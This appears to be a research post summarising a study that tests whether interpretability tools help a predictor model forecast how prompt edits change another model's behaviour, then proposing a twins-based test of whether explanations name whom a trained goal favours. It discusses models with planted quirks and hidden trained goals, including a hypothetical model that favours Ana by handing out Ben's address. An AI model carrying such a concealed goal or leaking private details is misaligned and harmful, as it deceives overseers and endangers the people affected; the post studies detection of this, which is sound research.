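An explanation of a model's goal should also help predict what the model will do when the situation changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this idea. An AI investigator looks for surprising behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function with inputs called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

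Another AI model, the predictor, then reads the original conversation and judges whether a given edit will change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues compared predictors that saw only the conversation with predictors that could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAEs. None of the tools improved predictions on either of the two main models tested.

The tools' outputs resembled a bag of concepts. They almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The autoencoder's text stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The missing relation is between a cause and an effect, not between two people, and the researchers note that some edits may have had effects that nobody could predict. They also suggest that the same tools do better on models with planted quirks because training often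 adds a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. Twins that have to choose between Ana and Ben wouldn't offer this clue, because both names are already in the prompt.

This kind of scoring would be less useful for goals given as instructions. If the conversation includes "Protect Ana from Ben", a predictor can work out the effect of swapping the names without any tool. With a trained goal, the conversation may not be enough to predict the effect. Suppose Ben asks for Ana's address and the model refuses. If the names were swapped, a model that favours Ana might give her Ben's address, while a model that never gives out addresses would refuse again. An explanation that lists "Ana", "Ben", "address" and "protection" fits both models. A predictor told "The model is protecting Ana from Ben" would expect the swap to matter, unlike one told "The model keeps addresses private".

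That refusal also shows the predictor which person the model may be favouring. To test whether an explanation identifies who the goal is for and against, the tester should use a conversation in which both twins behave alike, then ask the predictor whom the model would warn if it could send only one message. Over many pairs of twins, a predictor given only a list of concepts would be right 50% of the time. Its accuracy would be close to 100% with explanations that correctly name the favoured person, and close to 0% with explanations that consistently reverse the two people.
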